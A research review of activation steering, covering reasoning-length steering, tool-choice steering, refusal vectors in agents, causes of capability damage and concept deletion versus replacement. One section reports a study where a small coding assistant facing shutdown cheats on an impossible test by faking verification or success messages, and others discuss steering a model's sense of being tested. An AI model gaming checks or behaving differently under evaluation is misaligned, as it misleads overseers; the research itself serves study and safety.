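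In one LIBERO task, the robot had to put a mug in a microwave. Steering with a fixed strength made it lift the mug into the top of the microwave, whereas the learned controller reduced the strength while the mug was going in. The robot needed different amounts of upward steering at different moments, which a fixed strength can't provide.

### Fewer checks and different tool calls

Reasoning models write long chains of thought, and much of that text re-examines earlier work. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) built a steering vector that moves Alibaba's Qwen3 models from "about to check" toward "about to continue". This is a paired method because it specifies both the state to leave and the state to move toward. The vector comes from edited explanations, as in the rabbit-to-mouse experiment of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Vitenko took 35 points in a single solution where the model was about to write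 "Wait" or something similar, edited each explanation to predict the next step instead of doubt, and averaged the resulting differences. The method adds this vector at paragraph breaks in new solutions. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the added vector is as long as the activation.

On GSM8K, that model wrote 46 percent fewer tokens and lost only 0.8 points of accuracy. MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, cost it 3.1 points on average. The loss was zero at the easiest of five levels and 8.2 points at the hardest. On competition problems, every model size lost accuracy:

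| Qwen3 model | Unsteered accuracy (%) | Change with steering (points) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 50.0 | −7.0 | 14.1 |
| 8B | 72.7 | −3.2 | 11.1 |
| 30B | 76.6 | −5.4 | 11.6 |
| 235B | 83.4 | −5.6 | 22.5 |

Random vectors of the same length, added at the same places in the 1.7B model, changed accuracy by no more than 0.35 points on MATH-500 and an easy subset of GSM8K. The loss on MATH-500 therefore came from this particular direction, not from adding just any vector of that length. Lost checks are the most likely cause, though Vitenko cautions that the tests don't separate them from other effects of steering. The 1.7B model also switched into Chinese in 37 percent of its runs on competition problems.

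Another experiment suggests that late checks matter. On 387 practice questions, Vitenko stopped the model once it had given the same answer four times in a row. Accuracy was 13.7 points lower than when the model kept thinking. A classifier could predict fairly well from the activations when a useful check was about to start, but two attempts at more selective steering didn't improve the trade-off. On easy questions, the vector had little advantage over an instruction to be concise. The vector saved 43 percent of tokens and the instruction saved 37 percent, with a similar loss of accuracy.

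Steering can also make agents call outside tools, such as search engines, less often. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering*, Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026) computed the difference between activations at the heading "Reasoning" and at tool headings such as "Search" in five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Adding this vector made most models call tools less often, and ablating it made them call tools more often. On math problems, adding the vector nearly eliminated tool calls and lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on average. On questions that require current information, accuracy fell by 12 points.

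Chen and colleagues conclude that suppressing tool use is safer where a model can manage without tools. Their ablation results don't fit that conclusion well. In those runs the models made more tool calls than before, but they still lost 4.4 points in mathematics and 12.2 on current information, almost exactly what they lost when they made fewer calls. Mistral-Nemo made about 1.2 calls per question on current information with or without the added vector, yet its accuracy was 12 points lower with it. Something common to both interventions probably caused much of the loss. It could be the disturbance to the models' activations, or it could be the prompt, since the steered runs required a heading at the start of every turn and the baseline seems to have used an older prompt.

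Steering can also change which tool a model picks. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, took the difference between the average activations for two tools and added it once, just before the model named a tool. Eight models with 4 to 27 billion parameters switched to the chosen tool in 56 to 78 percent of 210 pairs, while random vectors of equal length switched at most three pairs in the models tested that way. Pairs with nearly the same meaning, such as sending an email and sending a message, never switched. Steering whether a model calls a tool at all also depends on the vector. In *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026), a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none of the models' decisions.

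Switching a model to a different tool doesn't necessarily produce a useful call. Some models adapted the arguments to the new tool, but others invented details, such as a restaurant the user hadn't mentioned. Wu and colleagues did not test whether a real service would accept the calls.

### Steering toward successful attempts

Steering toward competence can also raise task completion. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*, tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters in simulations of household chores, online shopping, science experiments and following instructions in a grid world. Their method looks up similar past tasks, contrasts activations from successful and failed attempts, and adds the resulting vector at every time step. If a task has no successes, the method contrasts useful steps with repeated or invalid ones.

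The table shows average scores over the four benchmarks, which combine success rates with partial rewards.

| Method | MiniCPM3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering or memory | 22.6 | 28.1 | 30.6 |
| One contrastive vector for the whole dataset | 18.6 | 16.8 | 22.8 |
| Vectors chosen for each task | 28.9 | 31.4 | 36.3 |
| Written step-by-step workflows | 32.7 | 34.2 | 37.9 |
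| Task vectors and workflows | 34.5 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

The single contrastive vector raised Qwen3-8B's success on household chores from 39.6 to 47.0 percent but cut its shopping score from 46.3 to 20.7, so a result from one benchmark can be misleading. Even a vector meant to help can make a model worse at a task if the direction doesn't suit that task. Written workflows worked better than steering alone for all three models, though combining the two worked better still.

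A robot study, *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), found that such a push doesn't always last. The method moves activations from those typical of failed runs toward those typical of successful ones. Activations followed the successful average throughout the steered runs that succeeded, but in those that failed, they shifted only partway or returned to the path of earlier failures.

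### Losing track of the task

A steered model may be able to do every step of a task and still get stuck repeating itself. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations whose follow-up questions depended on earlier replies. They tuned each method only on the first turn. With contrastive activation addition, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the steered concept dropped from 36 to 10 percent because the model fell into repetition loops. The share dropped from 93 to 80 percent with their own covariance method, and from 91 to 71 percent with a system prompt. This score detects loops, but a fluent reply that no longer addressed the question could still pass.

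Larger models have the same problem. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reports that in one test on Llama-3.3-70B, repeated four-word sequences rose from about 4 to 18 percent of a reply by the ninth turn. This happened with the method that kept activations furthest from their usual values, while a method that moved them much less stayed stable. When Vitenko raised the steering strength from 1.5 to 2 in the 235B model, 39 percent of its solutions reached the token limit. The scoring counts these solutions as wrong, so accuracy alone would not distinguish looping from a lack of mathematical ability.

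### Declining the task, or faking it

An agent that refuses a task may still be able to do it. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026), an independent study, compared the effect of refusal vectors in ordinary chat and in an agent setup with written reasoning and dummy tools. It measured the steering strength at which the effect reached half its full size. Gemma-3-12B reached that point in the agent setup at 62 percent of the chat strength, but Llama-3.1-8B needed about 21 percent more than in chat. A refusal vector tuned in chat could therefore make one agent turn down far more work than intended and have too little effect on another.

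A low refusal score can also reflect broken output rather than willingness. In OLMo-2-7B, the agent's refusal score rose almost to its maximum at a steering strength of 30, then dropped to about zero at 43, where the output had collapsed. Pinto excluded this case from the main conclusions for that reason. The tools were dummies, so the experiment measured willingness and coherence, not task completion.

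An agent can also make an unfinished task look finished. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a post by one researcher, follows up Anthropic's work on emotion vectors in Claude with a much smaller model, Google's Gemma-2-2B. In each scenario, a coding assistant has failed seven times to fix an impossible test and faces shutdown if the eighth attempt fails. The assistant can take a forbidden shortcut, such as setting a variable that falsely marks the solution as verified. The emotion vectors come from paired stories that contrast calm characters with desperate ones and confident characters with anxious ones. The table gives the percentage of 50 answers in which a judge model found cheating.

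| Shortcut | No steering | Away from calm and confident | Toward calm and confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a false "verified" variable | 26 | 4 | 44 |
| Copy a stored answer | 46 | 0 | 8 |
| Send a false success message | 56 | not reported | 43 |

With the first shortcut, a poorly designed automatic checker would record higher task completion when the model became calmer. This pattern doesn't hold for the other two shortcuts, where steering toward calm and confident reduced cheating.

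A second vector comes from contrasting stories of agents acting with and without authorization. In scenarios that presented the false success message as authorized, steering away from "authorized" cut cheating from 65 to 20 percent, while steering toward it raised cheating to 72 percent. Steering away lowered cheating by 5 to 45 points in seven of nine main conditions, but had no clear effect on a shortcut that wrote a false result to a database. On a harmless control task, which the post reports only for the authorization vector, the model completed 100 percent of its attempts at every steering strength tested. This result rules out a general collapse, but even 100 successes in 100 attempts would be compatible with a 3 percent failure rate. If each step of a 50-step task failed that often, the model would fail most such tasks.

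The post also subtracted directions from classifiers that predict cheating, which didn't consistently reduce cheating. The post attributes the difference to adding versus subtracting. But steering away from "authorized" is also subtraction, so the layer or the method used to find the directions is a more likely explanation.

This evidence is weak because the model is tiny by current standards and the judges often disagreed. In another experiment in the same post, one judge put the unsteered cheating rate for the false variable at 80 percent and another at 33 percent. LessWrong, a discussion forum, automatically rejected the post under its rule against text written or edited by language models.

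### How little is known about frontier agents

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how steering changes the share of long coding tasks that a frontier agent completes. The largest model in these experiments, Qwen3-235B, solved mathematics problems and did not act as an agent. The text agents that completed simulated tasks had at most 8 billion parameters, and OpenVLA had 7 billion.

Studies of tool use under steering mostly examine the tool call rather than whether the model finishes the task. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) notes that the work it surveys tests steering as an on-off choice or as a swap between two tools. The UK AI Security Institute has also checked tool calling under steering, but an agent can make valid calls and still fail the task. Wu and colleagues say they have not tested steering vectors inside a full agent loop. In a related experiment on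 20 airline-booking tasks, they replaced the model's chosen tool whenever its activations seemed to favor another. The change in completion rate ranged from −30 to +5 points across five models, and with so few tasks even the 30-point drop wasn't statistically significant.

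## Why does steering damage a model, and what limits the damage?

There are four main explanations for why steering harms a model's other work. A large push may create activations that the later layers never learned to process. The push changes an activation's length as well as its direction. The steering vector may overlap with concepts that the operator meant to leave alone. And a fixed vector alters every token, including the many that needed no correction. All four can be true at once, but they require different remedies.

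### Activations outside the usual region

During training, each layer processes only the activations that earlier layers produce, and these fill a small part of the available space. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this idea to model steering damage in *Why Steering Works*. They assume that when a language model handles an input reliably, its activations lie on or near a thin region they call a manifold. They also assume that later layers decode an activation less reliably the further it lies from that region, and that this causes most of the lost capability.

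Adding more and more of a steering vector moves the activation along a straight line, which eventually leaves the region. Xu and colleagues write the remaining validity D, between 0 and 1, as a function of steering strength α:

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)²/L)^(−p)

Here α₀ is the strength at which the line meets the region, L sets how far the activation can stray before validity drops much, and p sets how fast it drops. Positive and negative strengths have separate constants because models often respond more to a push in one direction than in the other.

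The formula feeds into two predictions. Preference is how strongly the model favours the target concept, and utility is how likely it is to write a sensible answer at all. Both are log odds:

preference = (kα + c) · D(α) + b

utility = u · D(α) + b′

The constant k measures how well the steering vector lines up with the concept. Steering raises preference through kα, but the decline in D lowers both preference and utility.

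Suppose that α₀ is 0, L is 4, p and k are 1, u is 5 and the other constants are zero:

| Strength | Validity D | Preference | Utility | Chance of a sensible answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 5.0 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 4.0 | 98% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 73% |

A strength of 4 produces no more of the concept than a strength of 1, and it ruins about a quarter of the answers. Bas and Novak saw the same rise and fall as they increased the steering strength. When α is near zero, D is roughly 1 − pα²/L, so the effect grows in proportion to α and the damage in proportion to α². Halving a small push halves its effect but cuts the damage to a quarter, which may be why mild steering so often appears harmless.

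Xu and colleagues fitted these formulas to results from Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B on three datasets. The utility curves accounted for at least 96 percent of the variation, and most of the preference curves for more than 95 percent. When the researchers scaled up LoRA updates and direct changes to one layer's weights, they got curves of the same shape, so this kind of damage isn't limited to editing activations.

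The good fit supports the shape of the curves more than it supports the explanation. Counting both directions, the preference formula has nine adjustable constants and the utility formula has eight, and the formulas represent distance from the region only through these constants. Any cause that made performance fall smoothly on both sides would give similar curves. The utility measure is also unusual because it adds the probabilities of two reference answers to each query, one with the concept and one without. If steering led the model to write a third answer that was just as good, its measured utility would fall.

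If the explanation is right, a good vector raises preference a lot before validity drops. Xu and colleagues train such vectors with a method called SPLIT. One part of its objective keeps both reference answers probable, and the other raises preference up to a set margin. On AxBench's combined score for concept, relevance and fluency, SPLIT vectors reached 1.65 out of 2 in both Gemma and Qwen, while the difference of means reached 1.06 and 1.00. Most of the improvement comes from training the vector rather than from SPLIT in particular, since an existing training method, RePS, scored 1.56 and 1.64. AxBench doesn't test knowledge or mathematics, so any damage to those abilities is still unknown.

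### Angle and length

Adding a vector turns an activation toward the concept and usually changes its length too. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, separated the two effects in seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They write an activation of length r as

h = r(c · s + √(1 − c²) · w)

where s is the concept's direction, c is the cosine between h and s, and w is the direction of everything else in the activation. Both s and w have length 1. The operator can then set the cosine to a target γ and separately multiply the length by β:

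h′ = βr(γ · s + √(1 − γ²) · w)

With β at 1, this is a pure rotation.

The researchers first checked whether models encode concepts in the direction or the length of their activations. They trained linear classifiers to detect sentiment, toxicity and truthfulness from the whole activation, from the activation rescaled to length 1, and from the length alone. On one sentiment dataset, the classifiers for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were right 92.5, 92.4 and 53.4 percent of the time, respectively. The other models showed the same pattern, with accuracy from length alone always between 45 and 58 percent.

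Length therefore carries almost no information about these concepts, which seems to favour rotation, but it still affected the damage. The table shows averages over the models and four datasets, with perplexity on Wikipedia text given as a multiple of the unsteered value.

| Target cosine γ | Change in steered behaviour (points) | Perplexity, length unchanged | Perplexity, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
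| 0.1 | +1.6 | 1.10 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | +6.0 | 1.71 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | +6.7 | 7.98 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | +3.5 | 151.8 | 83.5 |

Steering had nearly its full effect by a cosine of 0.3. Raising the cosine to 0.5 gained less than a point and made perplexity almost five times worse, and raising it to 0.7 weakened the behaviour. The extra length helped most where the model was already useless. A model whose perplexity has risen 84-fold is no more useful in practice than one whose perplexity has risen 152-fold. At 0.3, a setting an operator might use, the extra length made almost no difference.

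Even there, perplexity rose by about 70 percent, compared with 6.6 percent at the settings Raj chose. The rise was larger than average for the 70-billion-parameter model, at 19-fold for a cosine of 0.5. Larger models usually lost less in the studies described earlier, but those studies did not match the angle across models, so some of the apparent robustness may have come from smaller turns.

The formula suggests that length matters partly because rotating an activation toward a concept without changing its length shrinks everything else in it. If the activation starts at right angles to the concept, rotating it to a cosine of 0.7 shrinks the rest to 71 percent of its former size. Ordinary addition leaves the rest intact and reaches the same angle by making the activation 40 percent longer. When Aparin and Gaintseva tuned addition to hit the target cosine at each token, it did less damage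 than rotation at high targets, as measured by both perplexity and MMLU.

They suggest that a longer activation has more room for other information. But as Vu and Nguyen (2025) point out in *Angular Steering*, models such as Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 rescale each activation before attention and the MLP process it, so those components receive its direction but not its length. The layer then adds their output to the activation at its original length. If a badly distorted direction makes that output bad, the output changes a longer activation proportionally less. This would also explain the results, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

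Vu and Nguyen's own method rotates activations inside a fixed plane:

1. Compute the difference of means at many points in the network, and take the one most similar to the others as the first axis, b₁.
2. Find the direction along which these differences vary most from layer to layer, remove its overlap with b₁, and use the result as the second axis, b₂.
3. Replace the part of each activation that lies in the plane, h_P, with a part of equal length at a chosen angle θ.

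h′ = h − h_P + |h_P| · (cos θ · b₁ + sin θ · b₂)

The rotation leaves everything outside the plane unchanged. An adaptive version rotates only activations that already point partly toward b₁. The second axis, b₂, isn't a counterpart to b₁, so the operator has to try each angle to find out what it does. If b₁ and b₂ were instead the "test" and "real" directions from the earlier example, rotating h = (5, 1, 3) fully onto "real" would give about (0, 5.1, 3).

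Vu and Nguyen steered refusal in models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and tested the adaptive version at every 10 degrees of rotation on six short benchmarks. Accuracy mostly stayed close to normal, but each benchmark has only 100 questions, so a loss of several points could go unnoticed. The exception was Qwen2.5 3B, whose scores fell on every benchmark between 160 and 280 degrees, although on GSM8K it often found the right answer but put it in the wrong format. Without the adaptive rule, both 3-billion-parameter models often wrote incoherent text, and refusals appeared in other languages. The models with at least 7 billion parameters stayed coherent at every angle.

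### One direction carries several concepts

Vu and Nguyen attribute these failures to interference, in which several concepts share the steering plane and respond together. Interference is hard to avoid. Researchers generally believe that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, in which case the concepts' directions can't all be at right angles to one another.

When two concepts' directions overlap, the harm that steering one does to the other depends on whether the steered direction is subtracted or ablated. Suppose both directions have length 1 and the cosine between them is ρ. Subtracting the steered direction at strength α lowers the other concept's reading by αρ on every token, even tokens unrelated to either concept. If ρ is 0.1 and α is 10, the reading falls by 1. The effect of ablation depends on what the token contains. If it contains only the other concept, that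 concept's reading falls by a fraction ρ², or 1 percent when ρ is 0.1. One such overlap hardly matters, but a model has thousands of concepts, so the effects can add up.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested how sensitive models are to changes in the rest of an activation by turning that part about 11 degrees while keeping the concept's cosine and the length fixed. Perplexity rose by 22 or 23 percent, depending on the direction of the turn, and MMLU fell by just over a point. Perplexity rose by 32 to 43 percent when they turned it toward directions in which activations vary a lot, compared with 15 to 21 percent for random directions. These figures come from only a few combinations of models and datasets, but they fit the idea behind LEACE, which leaves alone variation that doesn't help to identify the concept.

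A finer way to limit interference is to steer individual numbers in an activation. A weight matrix W multiplies an activation x by adding up its columns:

Wx = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …

Scaling one entry of x therefore scales the contribution of one column, and different columns make different output words more likely. Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Llama 2 7B Chat answered 70.5 percent correctly without steering. Steering one entry of a single attention head's output raised this to 74.5 percent, while SADI, an existing method that steers whole blocks, reached 73.7 percent. Steering other entries lowered accuracy. Steering four helpful entries together raised accuracy further, and adding two harmful ones reduced the gain.

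In the experiment, helpful and harmful entries sat side by side. The winning entry was the best of about 32, so part of its lead may be luck. Steering it also made "yes" more likely in an example where "yes" was correct, so it may have shifted the model's answers toward "yes" in general without improving its reading.

Their method, AUSteer, chooses the entries automatically:

1. Run the model on pairs of good and bad answers.
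2. For each entry, count how often its value is higher for the good answer than for the bad one.
3. Select up to 100 entries with the most consistent differences in either direction.
4. Multiply an entry by 1 + αq if it was usually higher for good answers, or by 1 − αq if it was usually lower, where q is the share of pairs that agree.

If an entry is higher for the good answer in 90 percent of pairs and α is 0.5, the rule multiplies its value by 1.45. This adapts the push to the input, but it moves negative entries away from the values that go with good answers. An entry at 2 rises to 2.9, while an entry at −2 falls to −2.9.

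The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five commonsense and arithmetic datasets.

| Model | Unsteered | Contrastive activation addition | SADI | AUSteer on attention heads | AUSteer on MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 59.6 | 61.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.2 | 81.1 | 82.1 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6 | 80.6 | 80.8 | 83.2 | 81.5 |

In Gemma, choosing entries at random lowered AUSteer's score from 84.0 to 79.1, while replacing the scaling with a fixed vector lowered it to 82.1, so the choice of entries accounts for most of the benefit. Steering targeted these same tasks, so the scores measure its intended effect, not any loss of capability. The closest measure of that loss is a human rating of writing quality on open-ended prompts. AUSteer scored 0.1 or 0.2 points higher than SADI on a five-point scale, which shows little more than that its answers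 were no worse.

Feng and colleagues also report that turning helpful entries up consistently worked better than turning unhelpful ones down. This agrees with the case for adding something rather than only removing, although an unhelpful entry is not the same as an unwanted concept.

Another approach is to steer only the attention heads that cause the behaviour. Each layer has dozens of heads, which carry different information between tokens. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, find the relevant ones by transplanting outputs:

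1. Write 50 pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "respond in prose" and "respond in verse", and record the model's full answer to each.
2. Run the model on the prose prompt, but replace one head's output with the output it had on the verse prompt.
3. Measure how much more probable the verse answer is than the prose answer with this replacement in place.
4. Repeat for every head, rank them, and steer the top few percent.

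Testing every head separately is slow. A gradient-based approximation ranks them all with two forward passes and one backward pass, and it worked about as well in the experiments. The older ITI method instead trains a classifier on each head, so it can select heads that contain information about a concept but don't influence what the model writes.

For Qwen-14B, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues averaged the success rate over 120 combinations of steering strength and number of heads. With a difference-of-means vector, causal selection induced refusal 46 percent of the time, against 20 percent for ITI's selection and 25 percent for random heads. Causal selection reduced sycophancy 78 percent of the time, against 66 percent for ITI's selection and 64 percent for random heads, so random heads achieved most of the same success. Causal selection did worse than ITI's selection when the researchers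 replaced the heads' outputs with the average verse output, producing verse 20 percent of the time against 45 percent. A higher success rate would let an operator use a weaker push, but it doesn't by itself show that the model loses less of its other abilities.

### Tokens that needed no correction

Adding a fixed vector changes a model's activations by the same amount whether the model is writing a recipe or an insult, although only the insult needs steering. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026) show the harm in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* with a toy example, stopping a model from writing about bananas. They gave the model the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest, which had nothing to do with bananas. With ordinary vector addition, the model continued the story with text about programming.

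Their method, DSAS, adds a gate that decides how strongly to steer each token:

1. Collect 32 sentences with the unwanted behaviour and 32 neutral ones that steering should leave alone. The steering method itself also needs examples of the desired behaviour.
2. At each steered layer, average each sentence's activations over its tokens and reduce the averages to five numbers with PCA.
3. Train a logistic classifier to tell the unwanted sentences from the neutral ones.
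4. During use, apply the classifier to every token and use the probability it gives, g, as the gate.

h′ = (1 − g) · h + g · T(h)

T can be any steering method. If T adds a vector, the formula reduces to h′ = h + gαv, so a token with a gate of 0.05 is steered at a twentieth of the full strength. The gate varies the strength according to each token's content, whereas the feedback controllers for robots described earlier vary it according to the robot's movement.

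Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues compared gated and ungated steering as ways to reduce toxic writing. For each method, they chose the steering strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity by no more than 5 percent and lowering MMLU by no more than 3 percent.

| Model | Steering | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | None | 25.5 | 13.7 | 60.8 |
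| | Addition | 13.7 | 14.3 | 60.0 |
| | Addition with gate | 8.6 | 14.2 | 59.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 18.5 | 14.8 | 53.1 |
| | Addition | 4.5 | 15.5 | 51.8 |
| | Addition with gate | 3.5 | 14.8 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 29.4 | 10.7 | 74.2 |
| | Addition | 14.2 | 11.1 | 73.1 |
| | Addition with gate | 9.8 | 11.0 | 73.0 |

The gate reduced toxicity further, with about the same loss of usefulness. It also reduced toxicity more than CAST, which uses the input to determine whether to steer and left toxicity at 11.5, 14.1 and 11.1 percent in the three models.

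But the perplexity and MMLU tests contain little or no toxic text, so the gate should stay nearly shut. They measure how much steering harms the model when it isn't needed. When the gate opens, the push can be as strong as before or stronger, and the causes of damage described earlier still apply. In the banana experiment, gated addition at twice the usual strength removed the fruit on a prompt about a monkey eating bananas, but the text broke down into talk of numbers and files. With the same gated steering, the model continued the fairy tale sensibly.

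Gating therefore helps most with rare behaviours, and helps little when the concept is present almost everywhere. The model organism that Donnelly and colleagues trained classified more than 99 percent of MMLU questions as tests, so a gate that detected this would apply steering to almost every question.

### Steering during training

If the damage comes from steering the model during use, the operator can instead apply the vector during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, calls this preventative steering. A persona vector for a character trait, such as malice or sycophancy, is the difference between the model's mean activations when it answers under a prompt that encourages the trait and when it answers under one that discourages it.

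Preventative steering pushes a model toward an unwanted trait during training, which seems backwards. Suppose the training data would normally raise the sycophancy component of the model's activations from 0 to 3. If the operator adds those 3 units with a sycophancy vector, the model can fit the data without changing its weights to produce them. When the operator removes the vector, the component returns to about 0. If the operator added only 2 units, the weights would learn the remaining 1.

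The paper compares preventative steering with subtracting the vector from the finished model. Both methods reduced the unwanted traits, but preventative steering preserved more of the models' MMLU scores. This is probably partly because it doesn't change activations during use, so it doesn't steer tokens that don't need it.

The method applies only when the operator controls the fine-tuning and knows which trait to guard against. It can't be used to test how an existing model behaves when it stops representing a prompt as a test. Removing the vector also means the model runs under slightly different conditions from those it was trained in. If the operator supplied far too much of the trait, training might adjust the weights to counteract it, and the finished model would then overshoot in the opposite direction.

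### What the causes predict for a counterpart

Moving toward a counterpart can end at a plausible activation, such as the average "real" activation in the earlier example. The validity formula allows for this because α₀, the strength at which the line meets the usual region, can be nonzero. Pushing away from a concept can also end at an equally ordinary point, the neutral mean, if the model often processes neutral text.

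How far the activation has to travel also matters. Measure both concepts from the neutral mean, and suppose that their vectors have length 1 and a cosine of ρ. Pushing the concept back to neutral takes a move of length 1. Moving to the counterpart takes

√(2 − 2ρ)

Moving from a concept to its counterpart is a shorter move than removing the concept, which has length 1, only when the cosine ρ between their vectors is above 0.5. The "human grader" and "automated grader" vectors had a cosine of about 0.8, so the move between them is 0.63 long. If two concepts are at right angles, the move is 1.41 long. If damage grows with distance, moving to a close counterpart should therefore do less damage than removal. Moving to an unrelated concept should do more, unless ending at a familiar activation offsets the effect of the longer move.

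Interference is another reason to prefer a similar counterpart. When two concepts are alike, subtracting one from the other cancels much of what they share, including their overlap with other concepts that steering could disturb. A vector toward an unrelated counterpart overlaps with a second set of concepts. The banana experiment may show this effect. Its target examples were refusals, which no one would write in place of a sentence about a monkey's breakfast. With the same gate but a different steering method, the model replaced the bananas with apples, pears and oranges, a more sensible counterpart than the one the researchers had specified.

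The effect of length is less certain. Subtracting "test" shortens the example activation from 5.9 to 3.7, adding the paired difference shortens it only to 4.7, and exchanging the two coordinates keeps it at 5.9. In Aparin and Gaintseva's experiments, shortening activations by a tenth worsened the damage from strong rotations. But they were steering toward concepts, so the result may not apply to removing one.

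Steering away from a concept and steering toward its counterpart can both make needless edits, and a fixed vector can overshoot in either case, as in the earlier examples. Steering toward a counterpart should therefore have the largest advantage when the counterpart resembles the concept and occurs often in ordinary text, and when the push stops once the activation reaches it.

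## Which of the two costs less for the same effect?

No published study appears to have measured whether pushing a language model away from a concept reduces its capability more than moving it toward a counterpart does, when both change its behaviour equally. A few experiments address part of this question. In the closest one, which used an image generator, replacing a concept disturbed other images slightly less than erasing it did.

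### What a fair comparison needs

Both edits have to target the same concept in the same model at the same layers, because each of these affects how much capability the model loses. They also have to change the target behaviour equally and be evaluated on the same capability tests.

The condition researchers most often fail to meet is comparing the two methods at equal effect. Suppose that pushing away, at three strengths, reduces a behaviour by 10, 30 and 50 points and lowers MMLU by 0, 2 and 9 points. Moving toward the counterpart reduces the behaviour by 20, 40 and 60 points and lowers MMLU by 1, 4 and 12. For the same 40-point reduction in the behaviour, moving toward the counterpart lowers MMLU by 4 points, while pushing away needs more than its middle strength and lowers MMLU by about 5.5. Comparing the two at their middle strengths would wrongly favour pushing away, because it lowers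 MMLU by half as much there but also reduces the behaviour by 10 points less.

Both methods must also be able to succeed on the measure of effect. If the goal is to suppress "test", the right measure is how far test-like behaviour falls. Counting signs of "real" instead would make pushing away fail by definition.

A researcher could also hold the damage equal and compare the effects. Raj matched control directions to his steering vectors by how much they changed the model's output probabilities on unrelated prompts, and this worked for 94.7 percent of the controls he attempted. The same method would work for matching a vector away from "test" to a vector toward "real".

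### Deleting a concept or replacing it

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) separately tested the two halves of replacing a concept, pushing away from the old one and moving toward the new one. The method extends the Jacobian lens from single tokens to phrases such as "black hole". To find a phrase's direction, the researchers tell the model to remember the phrase and then give it a neutral sentence about Paris. They record the activations during that sentence and subtract the usual ones. The remainder should mostly represent the phrase.

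The test prompts depend on a concept that they never name. One describes the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, and the model has to infer "black hole" before it can answer "event horizon". Each prompt has a partner with the same relation but a different concept and answer. Full replacement removes the original concept's component and adds the partner concept's direction. One control only removes the component, and the other only adds the direction. The researchers ran 2,400 trials on each of five models.

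The table shows which answers were among the model's ten most likely after the edit, as a percentage of trials. The old answer fits the prompt, and the new one fits the partner concept. Trials with both answers in the top ten count under "old".

| Model | Deletion: new only | Deletion: old | Deletion: neither | Replacement: new only | Replacement: old | Replacement: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
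| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7 | 33.1 | 65.2 | 38.2 | 17.2 | 44.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 1.1 | 31.8 | 67.1 | 44.2 | 11.8 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.0 | 30.0 | 69.0 | 41.9 | 16.2 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1.2 | 43.2 | 55.6 | 15.7 | 31.8 | 52.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.5 | 41.7 | 56.8 | 59.0 | 3.8 | 37.2 |

Deletion almost never produced the new answer, as expected, since nothing in the edit points to it. Replacement was also better than deletion at removing the old answer in every model. Addition alone worked nearly as well as full replacement in Llama-3.3-70B, where it left only the new answer in 54.9 percent of trials. In the other models, also deleting the old concept made a larger difference.

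After deletion, neither answer was in the top ten in more than half of the trials. The model may have moved to a sensible third answer or become incoherent, and the rankings don't show which. With random directions as large as the added one, both answers were missing from the top ten in only 1 to 9 percent of trials, so a disturbance of that size doesn't usually push both out by itself.

These results don't establish which edit reduces the model's usefulness less for the same effect. Replacement combines deletion with an addition, so it was the larger edit, and it had the larger effect. The trials also recorded only answers and didn't test other abilities. The results do show that a fair comparison needs equally good vectors. When Gong and colleagues made full replacements with directions from Template Lens, an earlier method that relies on a fixed list of concepts, the new answer was the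 only one left in 1 to 10 percent of trials. In every model, that was worse than addition alone with their own directions.

### Erasing horses or turning them into motorcycles

Gaintseva and colleagues tested both erasure and switching but reported them separately. Their figures for SDXL, an image generator, can be compared because both experiments removed horses, edited the layers through which the text prompt guides the image, and had the same unsteered scores. One experiment removed the horse without replacing it, and the other replaced it with a motorcycle.

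The horse score below measures how well the images match the word "horse". Without steering, it was 71.0. The last four columns give the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much the images of other subjects changed, where 0 means no change.

| Edit | Strength | Horse score | Cow | Pig | Dog | Legislator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE erasure | 1 | 57.1 | 20.5 | 11.6 | 19.7 | 25.1 |
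| MidSteer switch | 1 | 51.2 | 23.9 | 12.4 | 20.7 | 27.2 |
| LEACE erasure | 1.5 | 49.6 | 26.0 | 14.1 | 23.7 | 29.6 |
| Plain erasure | 1 | 59.3 | 30.1 | 20.8 | 29.9 | 21.3 |
| Plain reflection | 2 | 52.1 | 42.7 | 18.9 | 28.6 | 24.6 |
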